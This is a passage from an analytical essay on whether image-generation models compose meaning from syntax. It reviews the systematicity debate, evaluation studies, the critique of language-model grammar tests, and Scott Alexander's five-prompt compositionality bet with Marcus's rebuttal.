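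These low rates make the models' trouble with "without a handbag" unsurprising. But the models still had plenty of examples, since 0.6% of 400 million captions is about 2.4 million. Rarity also matters less if the examples are varied. And the low rates can't explain the failures on reversed sentences, because "the plant waters the man" contains no negation and only one relation.

Training data can also help to check whether a model's success comes from copying. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) searched one model's training captions for a cow jumping over a candlestick. Two captions contained both "cow" and "candlestick", but neither described that scene. If the model draws the scene correctly, it can't have copied it from a training image whose caption described it. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this search for DALL·E 2.

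### Can systems of this kind do it?

Russin and colleagues trace the debate over step 5 to a 1988 article by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. People's understanding is systematic, in that someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are a poor model of the mind if they can't reproduce this behavior, and an uninteresting one if they can, because they could do so only by implementing a system of symbols and rules.

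The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the first half proves too much. Everyone in the debate agreed that a network can implement a symbolic system. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument rests on features common to all networks, so it would show that even those implementations aren't systematic.

Experiments have since made the first half harder to defend. Standard networks at first scored only about 1.2% on SCAN when the combinations missing from training involved "jump". A network that processed structure and content separately reached 78.4%, and a similar one reached 98.8%, both without explicit symbols. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni then got near-perfect results from a transformer by training it on many small problems that each required new combinations, though it still failed on entirely new kinds of problem. Russin and colleagues conclude that networks can plausibly reproduce the behavior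 that once seemed to require built-in symbols, but they call the results for vision and vision-language models mixed.

The failures leave open whether the models have learned something like symbols, and correct behavior wouldn't settle the question either. If researchers counted any system that behaves correctly as symbolic, the claim that symbols are necessary would become true by definition and would no longer explain anything.

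Image models have also had small successes. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) reports that a diffusion model generalized perfectly to new combinations on a synthetic task, but it warns against applying its observations directly to large models. The task also involves combining only a few properties, which doesn't require syntax. However, Wang, Fan and Pan trained small transformers that did learn to use word order to place two shapes.

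One working example, even a small one, is enough to refute "cannot". If "systems of this kind" means neural networks that turn text into pictures by removing noise, the broad claim looks false for simple relations. A narrower claim could still be true, such as that training on ordinary web captions never produces a general ability to use syntax. But that would be a claim about training rather than about computational principles, which are the subject of step 5.

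### Will more computing power help?

In their *Biolinguistics* article, Murphy and colleagues argue that deep learning has hit a "stubbornly resilient wall" in compositionality, and that more computing power alone will not readily get past it. They suggest combining networks with symbolic structure, such as explicit constituents and variables. They also concede that theoretical linguists had underestimated how much information about individual words contributes to composition.

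Their evidence comes from text. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. It correctly rejected all eleven ungrammatical sentences in one list but also rejected three of the five that the researchers considered grammatical. When they asked it for an ungrammatical sentence, it sometimes wrote a strange but grammatical one. In another test, it put only one of ten partly acceptable sentences in the right category.

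Several of these tests are poor evidence about whether a model builds meaning from syntax:

- Some of the answers are debatable. The model lost credit for rejecting "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which standard textbook accounts of "himself" also rule out. "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" is acceptable only if Saul is something that Jimmy can win.
- For a sentence about six chairs around a circular table, the prompt asked whether it was more likely that the chairs shared one table. The model gave the expected answer. The researchers faulted it for not explaining how the other reading could be true, but the prompt hadn't asked for that.
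- Other prompts asked for a syntactic tree "in line with Minimalist syntax", a theory that most English speakers have never heard of.

The researchers acknowledge that their samples are small and that they have no human scores for comparison. They also note that the bad trees may reflect a problem with the drawing module rather than with syntax. The same caution applies to DALL·E 2, because all of its answers were drawings.

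The claim about computing power is the least supported, because they tested one model at one reasoning setting. Testing it would require comparing reasoning settings or models of different sizes. More computation helped GPT-5 a great deal with the reduced relatives that Amouyal and colleagues used, but that is only one construction.

### Is attention the obstacle?

Vatsa and colleagues also doubt that scale will solve the problem, and their argument is about image models. Besides missing negation, they suggest that attention is unsuited to discrete logic such as "exactly three" or "none" because it blends information in continuous proportions. They also argue that common metrics score pictures well for looking plausible even when they break the prompt's constraints.

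Their main evidence for a deeper problem is that models do worse on combined constraints than their scores on single ones predict. They define an interference ratio:

ρ = (joint success rate) / (counting rate × spatial rate × negation rate)

If the three constraints succeed or fail independently, ρ is 1. In the paper's example, a model with a 70% success rate on each would then satisfy all three in 34.3% of pictures. With ρ at about 0.58, it would do so in only about 20%. These figures illustrate the formula and don't come from a particular model.

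Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque found that accuracy dropped when prompts combined more skills, which is a sign of such interference. But GPT-Image-2's *LogicVal* scores showed no interference for sets of three constraints. People also make more mistakes when they have more to keep track of, so interference alone doesn't show that a system can't compose.

The case for blaming attention is weaker. Language models use attention too, and You and colleagues found that they handle logical structure in text much better than image models handle it in pictures, so attention can't be the whole obstacle. Vatsa and colleagues add that satisfying many spatial constraints at once is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This matters little for a scene as small as three apples and a vase, and the same limit applies to human illustrators.

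Lenient metrics can explain why a failure went unnoticed or why developers didn't work on it, but not how it arises, unless developers train the model to score well on those metrics.

The systems have also changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes ChatGPT Images 2.0, a 2026 system that reasons about a prompt before drawing. Anyone who predicts that "systems of this kind" will fail needs to say whether that includes systems with a reasoning step.

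Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that language models provide evidence about language but don't replace linguistic theories. On their view, learning from statistics over strings of words doesn't show that a system lacks linguistic competence. This undercuts one argument for step 5, but they discuss text and don't show that any image model parses its prompts.

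### The bet on five prompts

The best-known attempt to settle the question was a bet on five prompts. In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image models would master compositionality within three years. In *My Bet*, Alexander writes that critics repeatedly find tasks that an AI fails and say that these tasks require true intelligence. He expected better models to solve them, while Vitor thought the failures came from the lack of an internal model of the world.

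Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures of each of these scenes:

- A stained glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth
- An oil painting, set in a factory, of a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- Digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
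- A 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- A farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

Alexander needed a fully correct picture for at least three of them, and the writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The best then available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI (Alexander had counted 3) |
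| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement that the bet was won |

The score depended partly on the judge. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader's post, gave Imagen 3 four out of five, but Alexander gave it only three because the fox had no lipstick.

Two of the prompts are also structurally ambiguous. "Wearing a top hat" can describe the cat or the man, and "wearing lipstick" can describe the fox or the astronaut. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen acknowledges that the cat prompt is ambiguous and reports that Surge AI's raters chose the more likely reading. Nine of DALL·E 3's ten pictures passed. In 2022, Alexander counted putting the lipstick on the astronaut as a mistake, although the prompt's grammar allows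 that reading.

### Marcus's reply

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that the result shows mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they or close variants could have entered the training data. A correct picture can also come from several different mechanisms, and success on a few prompts doesn't establish a general ability.

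That last point is right. If the five prompts were a random sample of prompts of similar difficulty, five successes out of five would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below about 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The actual prompts weren't a random sample, so they support an even weaker conclusion.

Memorization is a less convincing explanation. Marcus reports that GPT-4o also correctly drew a scene that wasn't among the five prompts, in which a scientist in a nightclub holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it, so the improvement evidently extended beyond those prompts.

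His main counterexample was a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

These are failures to follow the prompt, but they aren't clearly failures of syntax. Bears normally have one head, so a two-headed bear suggests that the model attached "three heads" to the bear but got the number wrong. If it had attached the phrase to the wrong noun, it might have drawn a three-headed doctor. The two arms seem to come from the training pictures, in which nearly everyone has two.

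Marcus found half a dozen counterexamples in less than an hour but doesn't say how many prompts succeeded. A model that is right 90% of the time would fail about six of sixty prompts. Hand-picked failures can refute the claim that a model has mastered compositionality, but they can't show how often it fails or that it lacks the ability altogether.

Alexander also reports in Astral Codex Ten that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper, with a red basketball under one arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long prompt after hearing it once, and predicts that models will overcome the problem when they can plan a picture and draw it in stages. On this account, the limit is one of performance. Alexander admits he has no proof, and the model, unlike the listener, can access the prompt throughout.

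Some failures disappeared quickly. In November 2024, ChatGPT was asked three times to draw a violin with strings but no bridge, and it included the bridge every time. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) repeated earlier prompts in July 2025, and ChatGPT drew the violin correctly. But new failures keep appearing. In *What scaling does and doesn’t buy you*, Marcus finds that Google's Nano Banana still has trouble with parts and wholes, and predicts that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

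That prediction could come true whether or not the models use syntax, because even a model that is right 99% of the time fails about once in a hundred prompts. A more useful prediction would cover new pairs of reversed sentences, chosen at random after the model's release, with a fixed number of pictures and judges who don't know which sentence produced which picture.

The choice of prompt affects what a failure shows. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asks every new model for the silhouette of a spider without its left front leg. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came closest, removing one leg but not the one requested. But "left" could mean the spider's left or the viewer's, and a silhouette doesn't show whether the spider has its back or its belly toward the viewer. A model could therefore understand the phrase and still remove a leg that the tester didn't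 mean.
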